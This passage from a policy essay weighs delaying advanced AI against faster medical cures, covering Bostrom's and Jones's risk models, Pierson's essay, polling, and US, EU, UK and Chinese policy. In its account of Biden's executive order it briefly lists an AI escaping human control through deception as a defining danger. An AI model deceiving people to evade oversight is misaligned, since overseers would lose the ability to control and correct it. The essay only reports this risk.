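The first term is the life people can expect during the wait. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and the chance that the launch succeeds. The wait that gives the most years is:

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. The formula gives these results:

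| Risk today | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes more sense when safety progress is very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate.

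One of the model's simplifications makes it greatly overstate how many people would die during a delay. A yearly risk of death of 1/40 matches the 40 years that the average person has left, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people, about 205 million, die each year. The actual figure is about 60 million, or 0.7 per cent, because most people are still far from the ages at which death is common. For a delay of a few years, the actual death rate matters. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under the model's formula is eight months, with a launch at a risk of nearly 19 per cent. With actual death rates, and some allowance for today's population growing older, the best delay is about ten years, when the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent.

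### What changes the recommended delay

Bostrom then considers what happens if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. The distant centuries lose most of their value, and the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, waiting postpones something better, and launching immediately is again the best choice in the model. But with these rates of discounting and safety progress, no improvement in the quality of life, however large, would justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 per cent.

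People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics. Using it lengthens most of the recommended waits but doesn't produce very long ones.

The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Safety researchers have to work on weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can study AGI itself and use it to help them. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress will be very fast for weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast for about a year, and then subject to diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, he would speed up AGI development to start this period of faster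 safety progress sooner.

This conclusion depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed. It also requires a developer that can tell when it has reached the critical stage and is able to stop there. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone.

Another version of the model treats the danger of a new system as uncertain. It starts by assuming that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Each time safety work lowers the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A very dangerous system will fail repeatedly, but one test can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best policy has no fixed launch date, because developers launch sooner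 after a series of passes and keep working after failures. The policy works only if decision-makers act on the test results.

Medical progress without superintelligence would mean fewer deaths while waiting for it. In Bostrom's example, if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay might make sense, since most people alive today could expect to live through it. If specialised models can deliver much better medicine, that weakens the case for rushing to superintelligence. But if weaker AI made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, more people would die during the delay.

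Bostrom does not claim that his models settle what governments should do. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful countries or becoming permanent by default.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. Society can choose how long to use the AI.

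In the model, how long society should use the AI depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. American agencies value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. Society should keep using the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, that limit is 10. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the limit would be 5, and society should never switch the AI on because the ratio is already about six.

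If using the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, how long society should use it depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ). When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ = 2, well-being can't rise above a ceiling. Society would then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

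In a second model, society decides once whether to use AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. AI may also halve the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting:

| Value of γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
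|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, longer lives raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent, while infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1 per cent. Wealth adds little because, on the model's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at today's income and 7 with infinite wealth, and ordinary growth would provide part of that difference anyway. The value of extra years has no such limit. Extra years are also, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live. If the future is not discounted, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50 per cent, because a 50 per cent chance of living 200 years is worth the same as a certainty of living 100.

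This explains why medicine is so important in arguments for fast AI. Someone who expects AI mostly to make people richer should accept little risk of extinction for it, while someone who expects it to double the human lifespan could reasonably accept much more. Doubling lifespan, however, would be a far greater achievement than curing the diseases in Amodei's forecast one at a time.

The 29 per cent limit, like Bostrom's 97 per cent, comes from comparing AI with never having it. Adding the option of waiting to the same model leads to much more cautious conclusions. With γ at 2 and the death rate halved, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. So a person could accept a 29 per cent risk if the alternative were never having AI, and still support a one-year delay that lowered the risk by half a percentage point. Jones recognises that it may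 be best to wait for as long as the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses and economic growth without AI, both of which make high risks harder to justify. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is the better choice in some further cases.

Spending on safety research could reduce the risk of catastrophe without postponing any cure, so it avoids much of the conflict between safety and medicine. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 per cent of national output a year could be justified, provided the money reduces the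 risk. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent a year was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the COVID pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

### Future people

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Counting just ten of these future people for each person alive today would lower the break-even risk reduction from 0.37 to 0.03 percentage points. Bostrom made the best-known argument that counts future people in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", which held that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper leaves that perspective for later work.

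Jones found that concern for the future can also justify accepting more risk. When he gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk in the infinite-wealth case with γ at 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI did not affect the death rate. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. However, this again compares having AI with never having it. If AI comes a year late, people born in 2200 will still have the cures, so a delay would do them very little harm, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born.

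*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that AI replacing humans would be a disaster for people alive now but not an astronomical loss. The second claim depends on whether a civilisation of AI systems would be valuable in itself, which is at least as uncertain as anything in the medical forecasts.

Shulman and Thornley give a different reply in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, pointing out that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even formula follows this approach by counting only people alive now.

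### Consent and unequal benefits

Bostrom's surgery comparison is probably weakest on consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that launches a dangerous AI system risks the lives of billions of people who never agreed, including many who would refuse.

Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. A woman with an incurable cancer might accept a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe for a treatment this year, and a government that slows AI makes that choice for her. No policy can respect both her wishes and those of a healthy neighbour who wants to wait, because the same risk falls on both. Consent still matters to who should decide, since an elected government can at least claim to act for both of them, while a company that profits from releasing the AI cannot.

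Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. A *prioritarian* view, which gives extra weight to the worst off, therefore favours moving faster. Jones's models give the same result for the poor, because extra income is worth more to them.

For poor people, however, this assumes that the treatments would reach them, but tuberculosis drugs often still do not. If new cures at first reached only half of those who needed them, the number of lives lost to a one-year delay in the main example would fall from 30 million to 15 million. Poor people would still bear the full risk of extinction. This objection would be much weaker if governments committed in advance to paying for access.

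Some philosophers doubt that extra years are worth as much to someone who has already lived a full life, perhaps 70 years. On that view, young people have more to lose from a catastrophe, and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth prolonging because illness and loneliness often come with it, and AI might cure the illness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that people close to death still tend to want more time. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

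### Unknown probabilities

Nobody can measure the probability that AI will kill everyone, and estimates differ enormously. The models' results can be very sensitive to this probability. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up", yet in his first model with γ = 1, raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best choice from using AI for 40 years to never using it.

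A decision about delay requires an estimate of how much the delay would lower the risk of catastrophe, not just a reliable estimate of the total risk. The reduction depends on what people do with the time. Engineers could reduce the risk a great deal if they spent a year fixing known faults. But if work moved to a less careful country during that year, the delay could increase the risk of catastrophe in addition to causing more deaths from disease.

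The break-even figure is still useful because it shows what someone has to believe to favour a delay. Two people may agree that a year of safety work would remove a twentieth of the risk of catastrophe but disagree about how large that risk is. If the risk is 10 per cent, the year removes 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the 0.37 needed when the whole delay reaches patients. If it is 1 per cent, the year removes 0.05 points, which is too little even when only a fifth of the delay reaches patients. It would be more useful for them to debate the size of the risk than when cancer drugs will arrive, since an estimate of the arrival date is unlikely to change either one's mind.

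Uncertainty is also a reason to favor choices that can be reversed. A government can end a delay if the evidence becomes reassuring, but extinction is permanent. However, the deaths that occur during a delay are permanent too, and a temporary rule can stay in force after it is no longer needed.

### Emma Pierson's essay

The choice is personal for Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she had her ovaries removed a few weeks earlier, at age 35. Carriers of her mutation have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and her mother developed it at 45. Amodei mentored Pierson before he co-founded Anthropic, and they both dreamed of using AI to detect cancer.

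Pierson still hopes for delays in building superhuman AI. She does not think it is likely to cure cancer soon, because nobody may experiment freely on cancer patients, whereas an AI system can play unlimited games of chess against itself. Most experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She also thinks scientists have barely used the systems they already have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe their ideas to an AI.

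Her other reason is that powerful AI will affect much more than medicine. She writes that she would cheer for its arrival if curing cancer were its only result. But she would wait longer for medical advances if that gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of meaning, according to the summary in AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026).

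Pierson thinks the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that institutions are unprepared. Anthropic first blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared someone might use it to make biological weapons. This left it far less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models. Days later the government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. The episode supports her point, but the harm to cancer research came from restricting a finished model, so slower development would have prevented that harm only if Anthropic had used the time to build a more precise filter.

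Pierson's willingness to wait is also weaker evidence than her essay's title suggests. She doubts that faster AI would cure her, so she expects to lose little by waiting. A patient who shared her values but believed Amodei's forecast might choose differently. And while she can accept a greater risk of cancer for herself, a slowdown would also impose that risk on other carriers of the mutation. Her essay is more persuasive in showing that people with a personal stake in a cure don't have to want the fastest possible AI.

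Some of the feared harms, such as surveillance or the loss of meaningful work, are also hard to fit into a count of deaths because they can ruin lives without ending them. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that people fear losing their agency and purpose, and that a cure for cancer would not reassure them. If she is right, both sides may be overestimating how much the medical argument can change people's minds.

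### What the public says

Many Americans want AI to cure diseases. In a survey of nearly 52,000 people in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48 per cent ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. The most common fear, shared by 64 per cent, was that AI would take jobs. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided on AI's present effect on health care.

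When pollsters set speed against caution, caution wins easily:

- In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent preferred rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.
- Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI in an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules.
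- In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes, eight in ten voters chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a more detailed survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. They preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI's opportunities by 69 to 19 per cent, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 per cent.

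In the same survey, older voters were the most worried about AI, although on Bostrom's reasoning they should be in the greatest hurry for it. Among those aged 65 and over, 73 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Older people may doubt that the cures would arrive in time for them, or care more about their grandchildren's safety than about living longer themselves. Bostrom allows for both possibilities, and says that what people want need not match what would be best for them.

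None of these results shows how people would trade cures against catastrophe. The questions about speed mentioned mistakes, general risks or competition with China, and respondents could choose "careful" without giving anything up. A more revealing poll could ask whether people would accept new cancer treatments arriving a year later if that lowered the chance of a global catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4, and then repeat the question with longer delays and smaller reductions in risk.

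## How policymakers have presented the choice

Politicians, like pollsters, have rarely asked people to weigh AI's potential to cure disease against the risk of catastrophe. American officials have cited its medical benefits in support of very different policies. President Joe Biden mentioned them while arguing for safeguards, Donald Trump's administration has done so while arguing for faster development, and a commission set up by Congress used them to argue that the United States must stay ahead of China.

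### Promise and peril in Biden's order

Biden opened his executive order of 30 October 2023 by writing that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects from biological weapons to housing. Biden mainly argued that the country had to reduce AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

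In medicine this is partly true, since doctors are unlikely to use tools they don't trust. But safeguards can also hold research back, as Anthropic's did when Fable 5 refused basic questions about biology. Biden promised to address the risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits, but did not explain how officials should judge whether a reduction was undue. Fist and colleagues complain that calls to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks have become a cliché, and that the proposals behind them often lack ambition. They prefer to ask which technologies should come first. For example, they want better systems for spotting new pathogens before AI makes such pathogens easier to design.

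The order also introduced an official term, "dual-use foundation model". It means a model that:

- learns from broad data, generally without people labelling it;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour;
- works in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy changes.

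Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

"Dual use" normally refers to both good and bad uses, but this definition lists only dangers. It also groups biological misuse with loss of control, although the two require different safeguards.

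Companies building these models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Until officials set a better threshold, the rule applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. This was a sensible way to cover specialised models, which can be dangerous even when small. ESM3, the protein model, took about 10²⁴ calculations, roughly ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. Still, computing power is a crude measure of danger, since MegaSyn used far less of it to generate thousands of candidate poisons.

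Biden's order did not require companies to get a licence, and they could legally release a model that had done badly in its safety tests. The medical measures were mostly plans and reports. Biden gave the health secretary a year to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development, and asked his science advisers for a public report on AI in research. He also told the health department to favour grants for responsible medical AI, including tools that profile patients' immune responses. He ordered a framework for DNA screening and a National Academies study to address biological misuse. The study appeared in March 2025.

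Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The revocation freed companies from the reporting rule, but it probably did little to speed up cures, because the order had not stopped anyone from building or using a medical model.

Some of Biden's approach returned in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service finds that the order sets several tasks similar to Biden's and expands voluntary oversight without requiring licences or approval before release. The security think tank CNAS (2026) sees it as an attempt to reconcile the administration's commitment to deregulation with what AI can now do. So Trump had accepted part of the case for early oversight before the dispute of September 2026,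 though the immediate reason was cyberattacks, not biology.

### The case for acceleration

At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance argued for rapid AI development. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He mentioned medicine only briefly, listing health care with job creation, national security and free expression among the fields that AI would revolutionise. He also said that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

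Vance's speech defended light regulation at home and attacked European rules on online platforms and privacy. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Most of this had little to do with cures. Rules about which posts a social network must remove don't affect how long a cancer trial takes. Privacy law is more relevant because it limits how researchers may use patients' records, but Vance objected to its legal costs for small companies.

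Vance asked who gains from regulation and warned that large companies may request safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. This is a reasonable suspicion, but he did not ask who would be harmed if an AI system failed. Many of those people would be neither its customers nor its investors.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan promises that AI will help Americans make new drugs, and some of its proposals would clearly help medicine, such as building automated laboratories, creating large scientific datasets and encouraging scientists to share their data. These measures address the shortage of good measurements that many critics of the AI companies also complain about.

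Other proposals in the plan have a much weaker connection to medicine. Faster permits for data centres would bring cures sooner only if the extra computing power led to better models and those models removed a real obstacle in drug development. The plan also directs agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws. Cutting a state's funding because it regulates the use of AI in hiring would not produce new medicines, and it might take money from a university hospital.

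The plan's section on biosecurity is closer to Biden's order. It predicts cures for new diseases, warns that AI could help malicious people make pathogens, and calls for stricter DNA screening. The administration therefore accepted that AI's benefits had to be weighed against the risk of biological misuse, even as it argued for speed in AI generally.

### The childhood cancer order

On 30 September 2025, Trump signed an executive order titled "Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer With Artificial Intelligence". According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), cancer kills more Americans aged 1 to 19 than any other disease, and the rate of new cases has risen by more than 40 per cent since 1975.

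The order builds on the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, which Trump started in 2019 to collect and share data about young patients. It calls for officials to combine data from different sources, use AI to predict how patients will respond to treatment, and make trials easier to join. Combining data suits childhood cancers, which are so rare that one hospital may see only a few patients with a particular type, and it could help researchers even with today's models. The order therefore gives good support to the case for public spending on medical data, but little to the claim that companies must build more powerful general models quickly.

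The order also contains less money than its title might suggest. Trump told officials to find more investment "from existing Federal funds", and the whole order depends on what Congress provides. The data initiative was already due to receive $50 million a year for ten years. GovCIO Media's *White House Backs AI-Powered Pediatric Cancer Research* reported another $50 million in research grants, and the health department said it was doubling the initiative's budget. That is a large increase for a small programme, but unless Congress enlarges the total, money from existing funds has to come from other work.

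### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's largest programme for AI in science. Trump launched it by order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the programme in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories.

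Trump presented the mission mainly as part of a race for technological dominance. The order doesn't mention disease or medicine, though it lists biotechnology among six priority fields, along with manufacturing, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and computer chips. The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives medicine more attention, saying that scientific progress has stalled since the 1990s despite soaring research budgets, and that new drug approvals have declined.

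The White House's claim about approvals is misleading. The Food and Drug Administration's drug centre approved about 31 new drugs a year in the 1990s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. The White House has a better case on productivity, because companies now spend far more on research for each approved drug. But much of that money goes on clinical trials, which a supercomputer at a nuclear laboratory will do little to shorten.

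In July 2026 the administration announced a large expansion. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the headline figure, while GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, and AIP, the American Institute of Physics, describe some of the smaller sums around it. The announcements differ in how firm they are:

| Date | Announcement | What it amounts to |
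|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than $320 million for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories | A commitment by the Department of Energy |
| March 2026 | $293 million for projects in more than 20 areas | An invitation to apply |
| July 2026 | 278 projects, with over $250 million from the Department of Energy | A selection of applicants, before final agreements |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million from companies and other partners | Pledges that may include services instead of cash |
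| July 2026 | Over $5 billion from more than 15 federal agencies | A total of many agencies' commitments |

These figures may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. Google's contribution was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units by which companies charge for the use of their models. AIP also reports that the Defense Department expected to commit more than $1.5 billion in all. If the White House's $5 billion includes that sum, about 30% of the total is for defence.

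Medicine does not feature prominently in the first projects either. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) highlights nuclear energy, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion. The largest project is a $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. This focus is to be expected from an energy department, but it makes the size of the Genesis Mission a poor guide to government spending on cures. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the portfolio had grown to 297 projects by October, and uses "super intelligence" as a name for the AI that the programme aims to bring to science.

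On 10 July 2026, more than seven months after the launch, Rep. Harder was still asking the White House to plan a role for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. He argued that including the NIH would extend the gains "directly to patients" (Office of Rep. Harder, 2026). The health department, which includes the NIH, joined 12 days later. HHS (2026) said its work would address chronic disease, a priority of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fierce Biotech reports that the wider commitments also cover childhood cancer and drug discovery.

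The NIH's part of the programme, described in *Bio Genesis Mission*, aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation, "from discovery to health impact", within five to ten years. This is much more modest than Amodei's tenfold speed-up, but it would still be hard to achieve. If it means halving the time a medicine takes to reach patients, a drug that now needs 12 years would have to arrive in six. Trials and review take seven of those 12 years, so even instantaneous discovery would not be enough. The NIH could get closer by helping hospitals start trials sooner and by paying for better ways to measure whether a drug works.

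There is a dispute over whether the programme adds to other research or partly replaces it. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who leads the programme, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. The dispute matters for medicine as well as physics because biologists use the department's X-ray sources to find the structures of proteins.

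### Competition with China

Officials who want the United States to move faster often point to China as the reason. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created and Senator Todd Young chaired, applied that argument to medicine. In its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission warned that China was pulling ahead and that the United States had only a few years to respond. It recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years and speeding up American innovation while trying to "slow China down".

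The report presents medicines partly as a source of national power. A country that depends on a rival for essential drugs could lose its supply in a crisis. The danger is real, but the best protection is probably stockpiles and factories in several countries. Inventing new drugs faster would not help much if one country still made the ingredients.

A cure also works for American patients if it was discovered abroad. Rentosertib, for example, comes from a company listed in Hong Kong, which tested it on patients in China. Slowing Chinese biotechnology could therefore delay medicines for Americans. The commission may still be right that the security benefits justify this, but it would then be accepting a delay much like the one that opponents of slower AI complain about.

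Describing the situation as a race can also make it more dangerous. Countries, like the companies in the University of Chicago model, may neglect safety to keep up with one another, and a catastrophe that began in one could harm people in all the others.

In December 2025 Congress acted on part of the commission's advice by restricting federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies in the annual defence law. The commission's proposals on data are more directly useful to medicine. In March 2026 Young and Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for biological data, so that scientists could more easily train AI on it. Common standards would help cancer researchers regardless of competition with China, but Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reports that the bill describes such data as a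 strategic asset for national security.

### What Congress has tried to encourage and restrict

A House hearing on 17 December 2025 focused mostly on misuse. The chairman, John Joyce, a physician, praised AI for speeding up drug discovery and then asked whether the country's safeguards were still adequate, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Representative Dan Crenshaw wanted to hear more about "the good parts". A witness named McKnight replied that tools for designing proteins can also work in reverse, helping scientists infer what an unfamiliar piece of DNA does. His team was developing software to detect engineered organisms.

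Representative Russ Fulcher asked which parts of Trump's May 2025 order on biological research could stop such threats. Another witness, Dr Pannu, pointed to DNA screening, which Congress could make mandatory, and noted that the White House had not yet released its policy on dangerous experiments. The members were discussing the misuse trade-off in fairly practical terms, without first having to settle how fast general AI should develop.

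In July 2026 members of Congress introduced a group of AI bills that The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* called contradictory. One, from Representative Michael McCaul, would use AI against childhood cancer. The Office of Rep. McCaul's *McCaul Introduces Legislation to Accelerate Breakthroughs in Pediatric Cancer by Leveraging AI* (2026) lists a Democrat, Ami Bera, and a Republican, Mike Kelly, as co-sponsors. On the same day two Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced the People-First Chatbot Act, which would bar companies from training chatbots on conversations with children and require monthly safety assessments. Foushee cited "recent tragedies involving AI chatbots", according to the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy* (2026).

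The two bills hardly conflict, although The Next Web concludes that Congress has not found a way to get quick cures from AI and also keep it safe. A hospital could use AI to analyse tumours while the law stopped a company from training on a teenager's private messages. The chatbot bill might cost AI companies some revenue and so slow their research slightly, but any effect on cancer patients would be very indirect.

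A bill on data centres comes closer to a real conflict. It would require owners to meet energy, environmental and economic standards before construction. If the standards delayed many data centres, researchers might have less computing power, but local residents would have more protection from pollution and higher electricity bills. These residents often don't share in the profits from the data centres.

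McCaul's bill, the *Accelerating Innovation (AI) for Kids with Cancer Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a coordinator in the White House and repeats much of Trump's childhood cancer order. It would authorise $100 million a year for the data initiative from 2027 to 2031, or $500 million in total, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The Next Web expects almost none of the July bills to pass.

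### Research budgets

The Trump administration promised faster cures but also tried to cut spending on medical research. Its budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the NIH by about 40 per cent, or roughly $18 billion a year. That is more than 300 times the extra $50 million for childhood cancer data. Congress rejected the cut and gave the NIH a small increase.

Some cuts did not need Congress's agreement. In 2025 the administration cancelled or froze thousands of NIH grants and began paying for more multi-year projects in advance, which left less money for new ones. In August, weeks before Trump signed the childhood cancer order, the National Cancer Institute said it would stop funding a long-running consortium that tests treatments for children's brain tumours and rely on another trial network. The same month, the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.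 The department said this didn't affect other uses of mRNA, such as cancer therapy. But vaccines that can be developed quickly are one of the main defences against a new virus, so the decision weakened protection against the biological threats that the AI Action Plan describes.

The administration could reply that bigger budgets have not produced proportionally more cures, and that AI will let scientists achieve more with less. This may eventually be true, but AI depends on measurements that publicly funded scientists make, such as the protein structures on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold. Cutting laboratory research to pay for AI could leave the models with too little data to train on.

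*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, that urges the government to shift funding from universities to individual scientists and systems ready for AI. Universities nonetheless lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis projects. They also run many of the hospitals that carry out clinical trials, the part of drug development where AI has helped least, so a large shift in funding could slow those trials.

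### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU has tried to regulate AI without regulating scientific research. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research, such as a model a university builds solely to study proteins. It also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that they wanted to respect freedom of science.

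A general model that a company sells to both biologists and banks does not qualify for the exemption. Its developer must assess serious risks if the model is powerful enough, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Unlike Biden's order, the Act has no lower threshold for biological models. So the exemption that spares medical researchers paperwork also covers some tools that could help someone design a pathogen. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would partly fill this gap by having experts monitor such tools.

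The EU also funds AI for science, but on a much smaller scale than its rhetoric might suggest. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot programme that pools computing power, data and talent for researchers. This is about a fiftieth of the Genesis Mission's headline figure, though the two sums don't cover the same things.

British governments have combined warnings about AI with light regulation. The 2023 policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* left the rules to existing regulators, so the medicines regulator handles AI in medicines. Later that year, the United Kingdom hosted a summit where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The government also set up an institute to test frontier models, mostly with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for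 the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill.

The United Kingdom's medical measures are unusually well matched to the obstacles in drug development. In 2025 the government put up to £8 million into OpenBind, a project to measure how hundreds of thousands of molecules attach to proteins, which will give AI models better data. It also set a target of starting commercial clinical trials within 150 days, down from more than 250. Neither measure depends on more powerful general AI, and patients would benefit from faster trials even if AI proved disappointing.

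Trump's claim that China will do nothing to hold AI back is only partly right. Chinese companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, which American companies don't have to do. But these rules mostly control what chatbots tell people, and they exempt models that companies and universities use only for their own research. A 2025 safety framework from Chinese standards bodies gives non-binding guidance that warns about loss of control and about AI spreading knowledge of biological weapons.

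Chinese leaders present AI mainly as a source of growth and as a technology all countries have a right to develop. In August 2025 the government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, which listed scientific research as the first field. China has also sped up drug regulation. In 2024 it began a pilot that cut the review of some clinical trial applications from 60 working days to 30, and it later extended the scheme. American officials who worry about losing a race in medicine might learn more from China's faster reviews than from its spending on AI.

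### The United Nations and the Vatican

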